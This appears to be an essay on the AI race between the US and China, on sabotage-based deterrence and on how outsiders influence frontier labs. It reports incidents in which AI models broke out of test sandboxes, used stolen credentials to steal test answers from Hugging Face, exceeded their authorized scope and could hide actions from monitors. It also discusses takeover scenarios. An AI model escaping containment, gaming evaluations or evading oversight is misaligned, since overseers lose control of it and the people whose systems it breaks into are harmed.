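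The Trump administration describes AI as a race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in the title, and in September 2026 Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet his administration has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Some members of Congress want a harder line. Quaggin (2026), in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, reports that Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks are worried about China eroding the American lead.

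Companies make a similar argument about their competitors. Anthropic has argued since its founding that a careful developer has to be at the frontier, because a company that falls behind has little say over the standards the industry and governments adopt. Working at the frontier may also help alignment research, because researchers can study the systems that worry them rather than guess from weaker ones, and can use the most capable AI as a research assistant.

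The company version of the plan requires much less than the national one. A laboratory can show that a safety measure is practical without dominating anyone or even being in first place. But unless competitors or regulators adopt the measure, the careful developer has only added one more participant to the race.

### Is anyone else racing?

American officials have some grounds for thinking that China will press ahead whatever the United States does. In their annual threat assessment in March 2026, US intelligence agencies concluded that China is the "most capable competitor" in AI and aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment and a Reuters report that China had told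 its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States for security reasons.

However, a country can aim to lead the world in AI without trying to reach superintelligence first. It could lead because its models are cheap, its factories use more robots and other countries build on its software. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, argues that China is seeking this kind of lead. Chinese companies rarely try to have the best model, preferring one that is good enough and competing on price and speed of adoption. People have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times, and China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly attributes the direction of Chinese AI to government priorities and constraints on the industry.

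In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI policy, looked for direct evidence of a Chinese race to AGI and found none in public rhetoric, in investment or in how China was concentrating its resources. Rendall and colleagues reached much the same view in October 2026, at least about what China says and does in public. *Against racing to AGI* adds that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers were publishing the weights of many of their best models. A government would be unlikely to let a company publish a model's weights if it thought the model could decide who rules the world.

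Some of this evidence is now more than a year old, and open release has another possible explanation. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls it a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. That may be true, but such a strategy would be aimed at market share and influence, which is different from a secret effort to build superintelligence. A better reason for caution is that China also runs models that aren't public, as security analyst Carlos Perez told The Cipher Brief. Outsiders therefore can't rule out a Chinese race to superintelligence, even though they see none.

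American companies have also helped spread the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after his 2025 inauguration that "America Must Win the AI War". In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators who were questioning him about a privacy scandal that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Governments should want evidence from people who don't sell AI, because these claims suit the executives who make them. That doesn't make the claims false, and some of the executives no doubt believe them.

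According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several Manhattan Project scientists later came to believe that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven much of their haste. The paper recommends that any government AGI project put serious intelligence work into finding out how far China has really got, for example by monitoring how much electricity its data centers use.

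The premise that someone will build it regardless is much stronger for a company than for the American government. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a study which found that the real race to AGI is mostly among companies with headquarters in the United States. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably carry on. But the American government has jurisdiction over most of the leading competitors. It could slow a large part of the race without asking China for anything, so it can't treat the whole race as something that will happen whatever it does.

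### Would it matter who won?

An authoritarian government with a decisive advantage could make its rule permanent at home and spread it abroad. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia if the United States remained a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would.

An AI capable of overpowering every foreign army could also overpower everyone else in its own country. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, the head of a government project or some part of the security establishment, would find it much easier to stage a coup. One safeguard would be an AI that refuses illegal orders from its own operators, as a soldier should. But people would have to decide which orders count as illegal and who makes that judgment. These decisions take time and public debate, but a government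 in a race would be working quickly and in secret.

It still matters who wins, because American courts and elections might survive a period of extreme concentration of power, and China has fewer such institutions. But the relevant comparison is with the United States as it would be after a secret crash program, so the difference is smaller than it first appears, and it disappears if the winner loses control of its AI.

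If the United States has to race because a rival's victory would badly threaten its security, China can make the same argument about an American victory. Dario Amodei has argued that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and reach an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman point out that statements like this give the Chinese and Russian governments good reason to fear for their security.

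### Can the leader stay ahead?

At most one side can win, and Rendall and colleagues warn that it might not be the United States. Estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from two or three months to about seven. The leader would have to keep a lead of that size before it could become decisive.

Security is a serious problem for any leader. *Against racing to AGI* cites an influential five-level security scale, on which a developer at level 5 could withstand the most determined attacks by the best-equipped states. In 2025, most observers put AI companies at level 2 or 3. The lead is about a few months, and moving up to level 4 or 5 would probably take much longer.

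The House report concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities that its developers extracted from American models. This suggests that China would be further behind on its own, which supporters of racing might find encouraging. But if so, every American advance also gives China something better to copy. The finding therefore supports spending money on protecting models more than building them faster.

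Perfect security would create a different problem. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for a leader whose rival believes that superintelligence would be decisive. The rival can keep up if it can steal the leader's work, but if it can't, it may conclude that an attack is the only way to avoid being dominated. They see three ways out of this dilemma. The rival might not realize what superintelligence would mean, but then it wouldn't be racing for it, and the leader would have less reason to race. The leader might hide the whole project, though its energy use, supply chains and staff would make this hard. Or the rival might hold back because it expects to win, but only if the race is so close that the leader has no spare time for safety.

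The dilemma is a good objection to the belief that a long, secure lead is safe. The objection is weaker if superintelligence is useful but not decisive, since few governments would start a war over a commercial disadvantage. But in that case there is also much less reason to fear being second.

### What would the winner do next?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks supporters of racing what the United States would do with its lead if it built AGI a year or two before China. In this scenario, China's leaders realize how badly they have miscalculated and begin a crash program, with the advantage of knowing that AGI is possible and roughly how to build it.

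The United States could try to prevent China from catching up. Gwern mentions hacking on a massive scale to cripple Chinese AI programs, or getting the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. These measures might preserve the lead, but they would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons, perhaps repeatedly, for as long as anyone there tried to build AGI. After the Second World War, the mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to bomb the Soviet Union before it had a nuclear arsenal. Gwern thinks this could in theory have preserved the American nuclear monopoly, but that there was never any chance the government would do it. Anyone who wants to win the race in order to stop all later competitors should say whether they would actually order such attacks.

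The winner could offer China some of the benefits of superintelligence in return for accepting a safety regime, as Aschenbrenner hoped. Rendall and colleagues object that he didn't make clear how this would work. He seemed to assume that China would not strike first, and that the United States could then intimidate it into agreeing or overthrow its government with acceptable losses. A temporary lead is also a weak bargaining position, because a rival that expects to catch up in a year can stall. If the lead looks permanent, the rival has more reason to agree but little reason to believe the winner's promises.

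Sharing the technology could remove China's reason to attack or to rush, but it would also give up the lead that the United States had taken risks to gain. Sharing only the methods for keeping AI under control seems more promising. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized people from using a nuclear weapon. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so the leader has a selfish reason to share these methods. But it could share the methods it already has without winning a race first.

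Or the winner could do little. The United States' economy would grow very fast for a year, by 10% or more according to Gwern, and then China would deploy its own AGI. The United States would be richer, but it would still face the rival it had feared, and China would now be in a hurry.

The best answer may be to spend the year on defense, which Gwern doesn't discuss. The leader could use its AI to find and fix weaknesses in software, stockpile protective equipment and develop better ways to check that other countries are keeping an agreement. This would make it less dangerous for the rival to catch up, without requiring anyone to stop it. How well it worked would depend on how much the AI could do before factories and public agencies became the bottleneck.

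Gwern dismisses the idea of asking the AGI for a plan, because a cleverer adviser doesn't help if the only plans that would work are ones the government is unwilling to carry out. That is a little too quick, since a much more capable AI might find an option nobody has thought of, or make an existing one easier to carry out. But this possibility is a poor reason to enter a race, because it means racing without knowing how winning would help and hoping the AGI will work that out.

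Gwern also asks who "you" refers to in these plans. The people who argue for a race may not control the result. An AI company might intend to share its technology generously, but the government could take it over. A president might promise to negotiate and then leave office.

### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

A lead gives a developer time for safety work, but racing to get it can take away more time than the lead provides. Suppose that without a race, developers would take 24 months to get from today's systems to fully automated AI research. With a race, the leader takes 12 months and finishes four months ahead of its rival. If it spends its whole lead on safety, it has had 16 months to prepare, eight fewer than without the race. Racing gains time for safety only if the rival would have gone just as fast anyway. In that case, the leader gains four months, if it is willing to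 use them.

The written policies of AI companies give some idea of whether they would pause development. Anthropic's safety policy used to include a pledge to pause if the company didn't have adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

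This change has a reasonable defense. If the most careful developer stops alone while its competitors are close behind, it may do little except put a less careful one in front. The policy also fits the racing argument, in which the leader slows down once its lead is large enough. But the leading American developers appear to be only weeks apart. A promise that depends on a significant lead is less likely to apply the closer the race is, and might never take effect.

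The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allows the company to loosen its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the clause much better than unconditional permission, but it still ties OpenAI's standards to a rival's behavior, and safeguards stronger than the rival's could still be weak if the rival has almost none. If several companies adopt clauses like this, one careless release could lower the requirements at all of them.

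Both policies leave the companies free to be more careful than they require, and companies have sometimes paused work. But the possibility that a company will slow down at the critical moment is not enough reason to support its racing. A more convincing policy would specify how large a lead is enough, who measures it and how much of it the company must give up by slowing down.

The American government has promised even less. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has said it will pursue "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a government that regards a safety regime as an important goal. On current evidence, the United States might win the race without setting up the safety regime that was supposed to justify racing.

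### How much danger does the race itself add?

*Against racing to AGI* disputes the view, often held by supporters of racing, that the dangers of advanced AI are fixed because someone will build it anyway, and that the only open question is who will be in charge. Part of its argument is a list of five separate ways that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A misaligned AI could take over. People could misuse an AI that obeys them perfectly. A country could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI. Rapid changes could damage one social system after another until they collapse together. Competition could push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until they no longer control their own societies.

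Technical alignment work would by itself prevent only a takeover by a misaligned AI. It might help with the other risks, but they also require laws, negotiations and institutional changes, and faster AI research doesn't speed up legislation. This weakens the argument that the leader can make everything safe by spending a few months on alignment at the end of the race.

Racing also makes safety research less useful. *Against racing to AGI* uses a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's "safety range" is the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and its "capability frontier" is the highest level it has reached. The developer is safe as long as its frontier stays within its range. Tests for dangerous capabilities show when the frontier is getting too close to the limit of that range, but the warning only helps a developer that can stop. If development is twice as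 fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of AI, or to use it for safety work, before the next one replaces it.

War is the danger companies most often leave out when they argue for racing. Rendall and colleagues think a race would encourage governments to automate more military decisions, perhaps including the decision to launch nuclear weapons. It would also make power harder to judge, because nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles. Each side might therefore overestimate its chances in a war. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status could already draw the United States and China into a conflict.

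They are less sure that either country would attack the other's data centers. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a government seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States took that risk during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

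Katzke and Futerman turn this into a general objection to racing. The more decisive superintelligence would be, the more reason a country has to want it first, but the race also becomes more dangerous. An AI that could defeat any army would also threaten the country that built it if it escaped control. And a lead can probably become decisive only if capability rises extremely quickly around that point, which is when methods of control are most likely to fail.

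They allow that a rational state might go ahead. In one of their examples, the United States is about to finish a superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build one instead. If the United States considers losing control and Chinese dominance equally bad, it will go ahead, because it prefers a 10% chance of disaster to a 20% one.

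The example starts at the end of the race, though. The following variation, which is not in the paper, starts earlier. Suppose the United States is deciding whether to begin a race. It has an 80% chance of winning, unless the race causes a war first, which has a 5% chance of happening. If it wins, it still has a 10% chance of losing control of the AI. Racing then leads to war, defeat or loss of control about 32% of the time. It is the better choice only if China is more than 32% likely to build superintelligence when the United States holds back. The evidence on China's aims therefore matters more than almost any other evidence in the argument.

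The result also depends on how much worse one disaster is than the other. If China had the same 10% chance of losing control in Katzke and Futerman's original example, going ahead would stop being the better choice for the United States once losing control was more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. People have long disagreed about comparisons like this. The physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending the human race, while some Cold Warriors used the slogan "Better dead than Red".

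As a national plan, racing looks unsound on present evidence. China doesn't appear to be in the race that would justify it, the American lead is short and hard to protect, and nobody in charge has committed to using that lead to work on safety. A company has a better case for staying near the front, because its competitors are racing. But that only gives it a reason to keep up with them, not to push the frontier forward faster than they would.

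### Could states deter a race by threatening sabotage?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes an alternative to racing called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who took out the newspaper advertisement. Under this plan, if one state made a bid for dominance through superintelligence, others would sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks if necessary, and as a last resort by bombing data centers. Because every state would expect this, none would try.

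The proposal accounts for the fear of being dominated without calling for everyone to go faster. A state that is behind doesn't need to catch up, since sabotaging a rival's project should be much cheaper than matching it. A leader that expects sabotage also gains little from rushing. If the threat of sabotage worked, it would slow everyone down and give researchers and governments more time.

*Against racing to AGI* discusses the proposal sympathetically but doubts that it could last. Destroying a data center doesn't erase a better algorithm that researchers already know. As software and chips improve, developers will be able to do more with less hardware and spread it over more places. Sabotage would then delay progress without stopping it, and the threat would become harder to carry out each year. This matters especially for recursive self-improvement, since a software feedback loop could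 run on chips that a developer already has.

Better defenses could make the arrangement more dangerous. If a developer used its AI to fix every weakness in its software and watch every employee, rivals might no longer be able to sabotage the project quietly. They would have to choose between accepting its success and firing missiles. They might also choose on bad information and, for instance, attack a data center they wrongly believed was training the most advanced AI.

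Deterrence also requires governments to agree on what they are deterring. A missile launch is easier to define than the point at which ordinary AI research becomes a bid for dominance, especially if, as Ord argues, an intelligence explosion would be hard to spot early. A state that waits for certainty might act too late, while one that acts early might start a war over an ordinary commercial product. For the threat to work, each government must also believe that its rivals take superintelligence seriously enough to attack over it. Rendall and colleagues' doubts about preventive war are reassuring in general, but they weaken a plan that depends on governments finding the threat of attack credible.

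States might also build AI systems specifically to outmaneuver and sabotage one another, which could encourage the power-seeking that makes AI hard to control. *Against racing to AGI* leaves open how much this would add to the risk, because countries would train AI to favor their own interests anyway. It also leaves open whether deterrence or an open race would be more likely to end in nuclear war. It concludes that deterrence deserves further study, especially as an emergency measure if a rival were close to a decisive advantage, but that states would need to use the time gained to reach an agreement.

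## Can the leading developer be influenced instead?

An actor that can't win the race, or shouldn't try to, may still be able to change how the leader behaves. Most people who worry about recursive self-improvement are in this position. A philanthropist, a safety researcher or the government of a small country will never train a frontier model. But the leader needs staff, money, customers and legal permission to operate, and anyone who can withhold one of these has some power over it.

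Influencing the leading developer takes far fewer resources than racing it, and it doesn't add a competitor that would push others to hurry. But a company can usually refuse. By the end of 2026, people had tried often enough to give some idea of what makes companies change their plans.

### What to ask for

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, described two ways of thinking about this in his 2021 series on the "most important century". In the "competition frame", the most important question is who makes the decisions when AI transforms the world, so the aim is to get the right people in front. In the "caution frame", it is how carefully everyone proceeds, because a careless developer could cause a disaster whatever its values. Karnofsky worried that people would overrate the competition frame because helping the good side win is exciting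 and often profitable, and because people tend to be too sure which side is good.

The two frames lead to different requests. Someone who thinks mainly about competition would ask the leader to keep its methods secret and promise to share power if it wins. Someone who thinks mainly about caution would ask it to slow down at dangerous points, let outsiders inspect its work and share its safety methods with rivals.

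The requests sometimes conflict. If Anthropic published exactly how it automates its research, outsiders could judge the danger better, but competitors could also catch up faster. Other requests make sense in both frames, such as protecting models from theft and making sure that no executive can command the most powerful AI alone. Those are a good place to start for anyone unsure which frame is right. Among the other requests, the weakness of the case for racing is a reason to put the cautious ones first.

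### Joining the leader

A developer that is behind could stop competing and help the leader instead. OpenAI promised to do this in its 2018 Charter because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The two would agree on details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

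In theory, a runner-up could reduce the risk by joining the leader. In the example from *Racing to the Precipice*, a lead of 0.2 meant a 60% chance of disaster. If the runner-up joined the leader and the next team was 0.4 behind, the leader could be twice as careful without falling behind, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%. The leader would also gain researchers and chips that it could use for safety.

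But OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival shared its values and whether it was close enough to AGI, and nobody could enforce the promise. A company that believes it is the most careful developer will rarely decide that another deserves its help. A deal between two of the biggest AI companies might also raise problems under competition law, and would need the consent of investors who had put in money expecting their company to win.

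For some years OpenAI presented the promise as a real safeguard. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentions the promise alongside a cap on shareholders' returns, which was meant to keep the company from risking a catastrophe for profit. OpenAI has since given up the cap. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, found no mention of stepping aside in the principles OpenAI published in April 2026, although the Charter was still on its website in June. According to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, the company has also changed its mission statement six times in nine years and eventually removed the word "safely".

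OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise, and left it out of its new principles around the time it began to look realistic that someone would reach AGI within two years. A stronger version would name an outside judge and settle the terms before anyone knows which company will have to step aside.

### Owners and directors

Money can buy a say in a company, especially early on. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. By April 2026, according to Desmarais, Anthropic was valued at $800 billion, about the same as OpenAI. At that valuation, $30 million would buy less than 0.004% of either company.

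How much influence a board seat gives depends on the board's real power, which OpenAI's directors tested in November 2023. They ran the nonprofit that controlled the company and had no duty to make money for investors. On November 17 they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal authority to do this, but their decision did not hold.

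When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on its board. Within days, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

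The threat of a mass departure put the most pressure on the directors. They had authority over the company, but little would have been left to control without its researchers, and Microsoft had the chips those researchers needed to resume their work immediately. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion.

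It's unclear how much the dismissal had to do with safety, so it doesn't cleanly test whether a board can make a company safer. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that worries about product safety or the pace of development did not cause it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Either way, directors who want to do something drastic need the support of much of the staff first.

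Ordinary shareholders have become another source of pressure. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (September 2026) said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the market's likely reaction gave them a strong incentive not to slow down. AI stocks fell that week after several chief executives called for slower development. Anthropic listed on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Eleven days later Amodei announced that the company was delaying its next big training run by at least six weeks. So the listing didn't prevent a short delay, though investors might object much more to one that cost a year of sales.

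### Customers and governments

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to use its power as a customer to get Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use. Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government labeled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude. On February 28 OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon instead. Some users then boycotted ChatGPT in favor of Claude, and nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist the military's pressure, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports.

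The Pentagon, a very large customer, failed to persuade its supplier to reduce restrictions, but it did find another supplier. Customers have the most leverage when they can easily go elsewhere and the supplier can't replace their money. They may also use that leverage to push for less caution, as the Pentagon did.

A company can't easily escape its home government's laws. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the government as acting with few rules and little transparency, so these interventions are not a good model for regulation. But officials changed both companies' behavior within weeks, without having to persuade anyone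 that the danger was real.

These restrictions applied to the release of models, but recursive self-improvement happens inside a company before any release. A developer that can't sell its best model can still use it for research. It loses revenue, but it frees the chips that customers would have used. To influence self-improvement directly, a government would have to regulate training and internal use.

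Instead, the White House chose a voluntary accord, which Trump signed on September 29 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists the four layers each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee both sets of checks. No federal agency supervises the accord, and there is no penalty for ignoring it.

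Public alarm and the companies' own requests for oversight seem to have produced the accord, rather than pressure that its signers resisted. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. But the accord spread a weaker form of outside checking to companies that hadn't made that promise.

It also now has some deadlines. After a meeting on December 3, the White House said that the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will at least know if a company misses them. But a company could meet every deadline and still automate its research as fast as it liked, because none of the four layers limits speed.

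Countries without a frontier developer have fewer legal powers. In September 2026, after several heads of state called for international control of frontier AI, Brakel urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe (*We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*, 2026). Brakel, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, didn't specify what kind of pressure a country with no jurisdiction over the companies could apply.

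### What a letter can do

A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development, but didn't ask any company to slow down at the time. The statement had 1,171 signatures at one count and gained more later.

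This was partly the companies' own project, not just pressure from their employees. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both companies then officially endorsed it, and OpenAI added that the world may need to control the pace of AI "at some point in the future". Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reproduces both statements and reports that Mark Zuckerberg objected the same day, although Meta's chief scientist had signed.

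In 2023, OpenAI's employees made a specific demand of their own board and threatened to leave if it wasn't met. In 2026, a much larger group from several companies asked someone other than their own boards to act, and made no threat. A similar threat over safety would also be harder to make. OpenAI's employees had jobs waiting at Microsoft, but researchers who leave because the whole industry is moving too fast might have to give up their field.

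The letter may also have helped by showing developers that rivals' senior staff share their fears, which could make restraint easier if developers are in a Stag Hunt. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Amodei also borrowed the signers' phrase for the title of his September essay and linked to their statement in it.

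### What a resignation can do

On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts on X, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model its basic abilities. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he considered the companies' safety work too weak to withstand competitive pressure, rather than fake. He also didn't think private companies should be making this decision alone.

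He later told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as advertising for the power of the company's products.

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He kept his job after putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and saying that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

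Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei gave reasons other than the resignation for writing it, and its detailed plan for the whole industry probably took more than four days to prepare. Before Coxon resigned, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws had also urged the companies to coordinate on pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Coxon may have affected the timing of the essay and the attention it got, but he had no visible effect on the law. By the end of November, Congress had passed nothing in response to any of these appeals, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

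A resignation also works only once. By resigning, an employee can alert the public to something the company would rather not discuss, but they lose their access and their say in later internal debates.

### Did incidents do more than persuasion?

The Hugging Face incident happened while OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. OpenAI disclosed that two models, one of them unreleased, broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the open internet. They then used stolen credentials and other methods to get into Hugging Face's live systems and steal the answers to the test. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in by itself and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small.

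Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training. Over the following months, companies held back several more times:

| What the company did | What came just before | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training (summer) | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Two weeks of reinforcement learning for models meant for release |
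| OpenAI restricted work on Astra (August) | Early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities | Other projects took up most of the computing power |
| Anthropic paused some evaluations (summer) | Its models got into real computer systems during tests | It added monitoring and guardrails |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models (September) | A research model got limited access to the internet | Training resumed on October 1 |
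| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | In internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope | OpenAI dropped the public release planned for October |
| Anthropic delayed its next big training run (November) | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, while smaller research continued |

In five of the six cases, the company was reacting to something its own models had done or seemed able to do. None of the five followed a new argument. People had warned for years that AI might escape its limits, and in June Anthropic had proposed a global mechanism for slowing down but had not slowed down itself.

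Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, similarly credits his own change of mind to the Hugging Face incident and to AI's much faster progress since about the summer, which came mainly from AI helping to build AI. He thinks a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He had rejected earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from, so nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Martin also puts the Hugging Face incident first among his reasons for the shift in opinion. Coxon thought warning shots like it had made deals among American laboratories more feasible, according to the text of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*.

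Anthropic's November delay is the change most likely to have come from persuasion. Amodei said the company had decided to demand a higher standard of alignment and safety before training the next generation of models. Shortly before, Axios had reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of that report. Staff pressure probably contributed, but outsiders can't tell how much, and the same employees had also seen the summer's incidents.

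This kind of evidence is somewhat biased toward incidents, because a company can point to the date of an incident, while persuasion may work over years and leave no trace. Someone inside OpenAI had to argue that a break-in was a reason to stop training rather than a bug to fix. Still, on the public record, incidents led companies to act sooner and go further than letters or resignations did.

That isn't very comforting, because a company that reacts to an incident tends to fix whatever caused it. OpenAI used its September pause to block internet access and have teams of agents search for ways out of their restricted environments. It then fixed the flaws they found and resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These sensible repairs make fast self-improvement more secure without slowing it. Relying on incidents also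 assumes that people will still be able to respond after the first really serious one.

The best use of persuasion may therefore be to prepare for the next incident. Executives who have just had a scare will look for something to do, and are more likely to choose a measure that somebody has already worked out in detail. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, were able to investigate the Hugging Face attack within weeks partly because they already had the expertise and contacts at OpenAI.

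### Does working inside help or hurt?

Someone who joins a leading developer to make it safer may also speed up its AI development. This is most obvious in a job like Coxon's, since better pretraining means more capable models. Safety work can have the same effect. An AI system that reliably does what people ask is a better product and a better research assistant, so the company has more reason to hand research over to it.

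The usual reply is that the company would have hired somebody else, and if that person would have been about as good, taking the job barely changes how fast the company moves. But the same reasoning limits how much good an insider can do, unless they care more about safety than their replacement would and have some chance to act on it. A researcher who builds monitoring systems or can delay a release therefore has a better case for taking the job than one who makes training more efficient.

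A company can also race even when its staff understand the danger. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but raced anyway because they believed nobody else would behave responsibly. But insiders can change what a company works on. UA.News reports that during the November delay Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

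Outside critics need a company's permission to see its models and records, so they may soften their criticism to keep it. Insiders who talk to them can also get into trouble. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He feared the company would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns and said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both accounts, and no public evidence settles which is right. The three also warned that their firing was having a chilling effect on their former colleagues, which could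 be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing them.

METR still seems willing to criticize OpenAI. On October 22, a few weeks after the firings, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations hadn't verified this.

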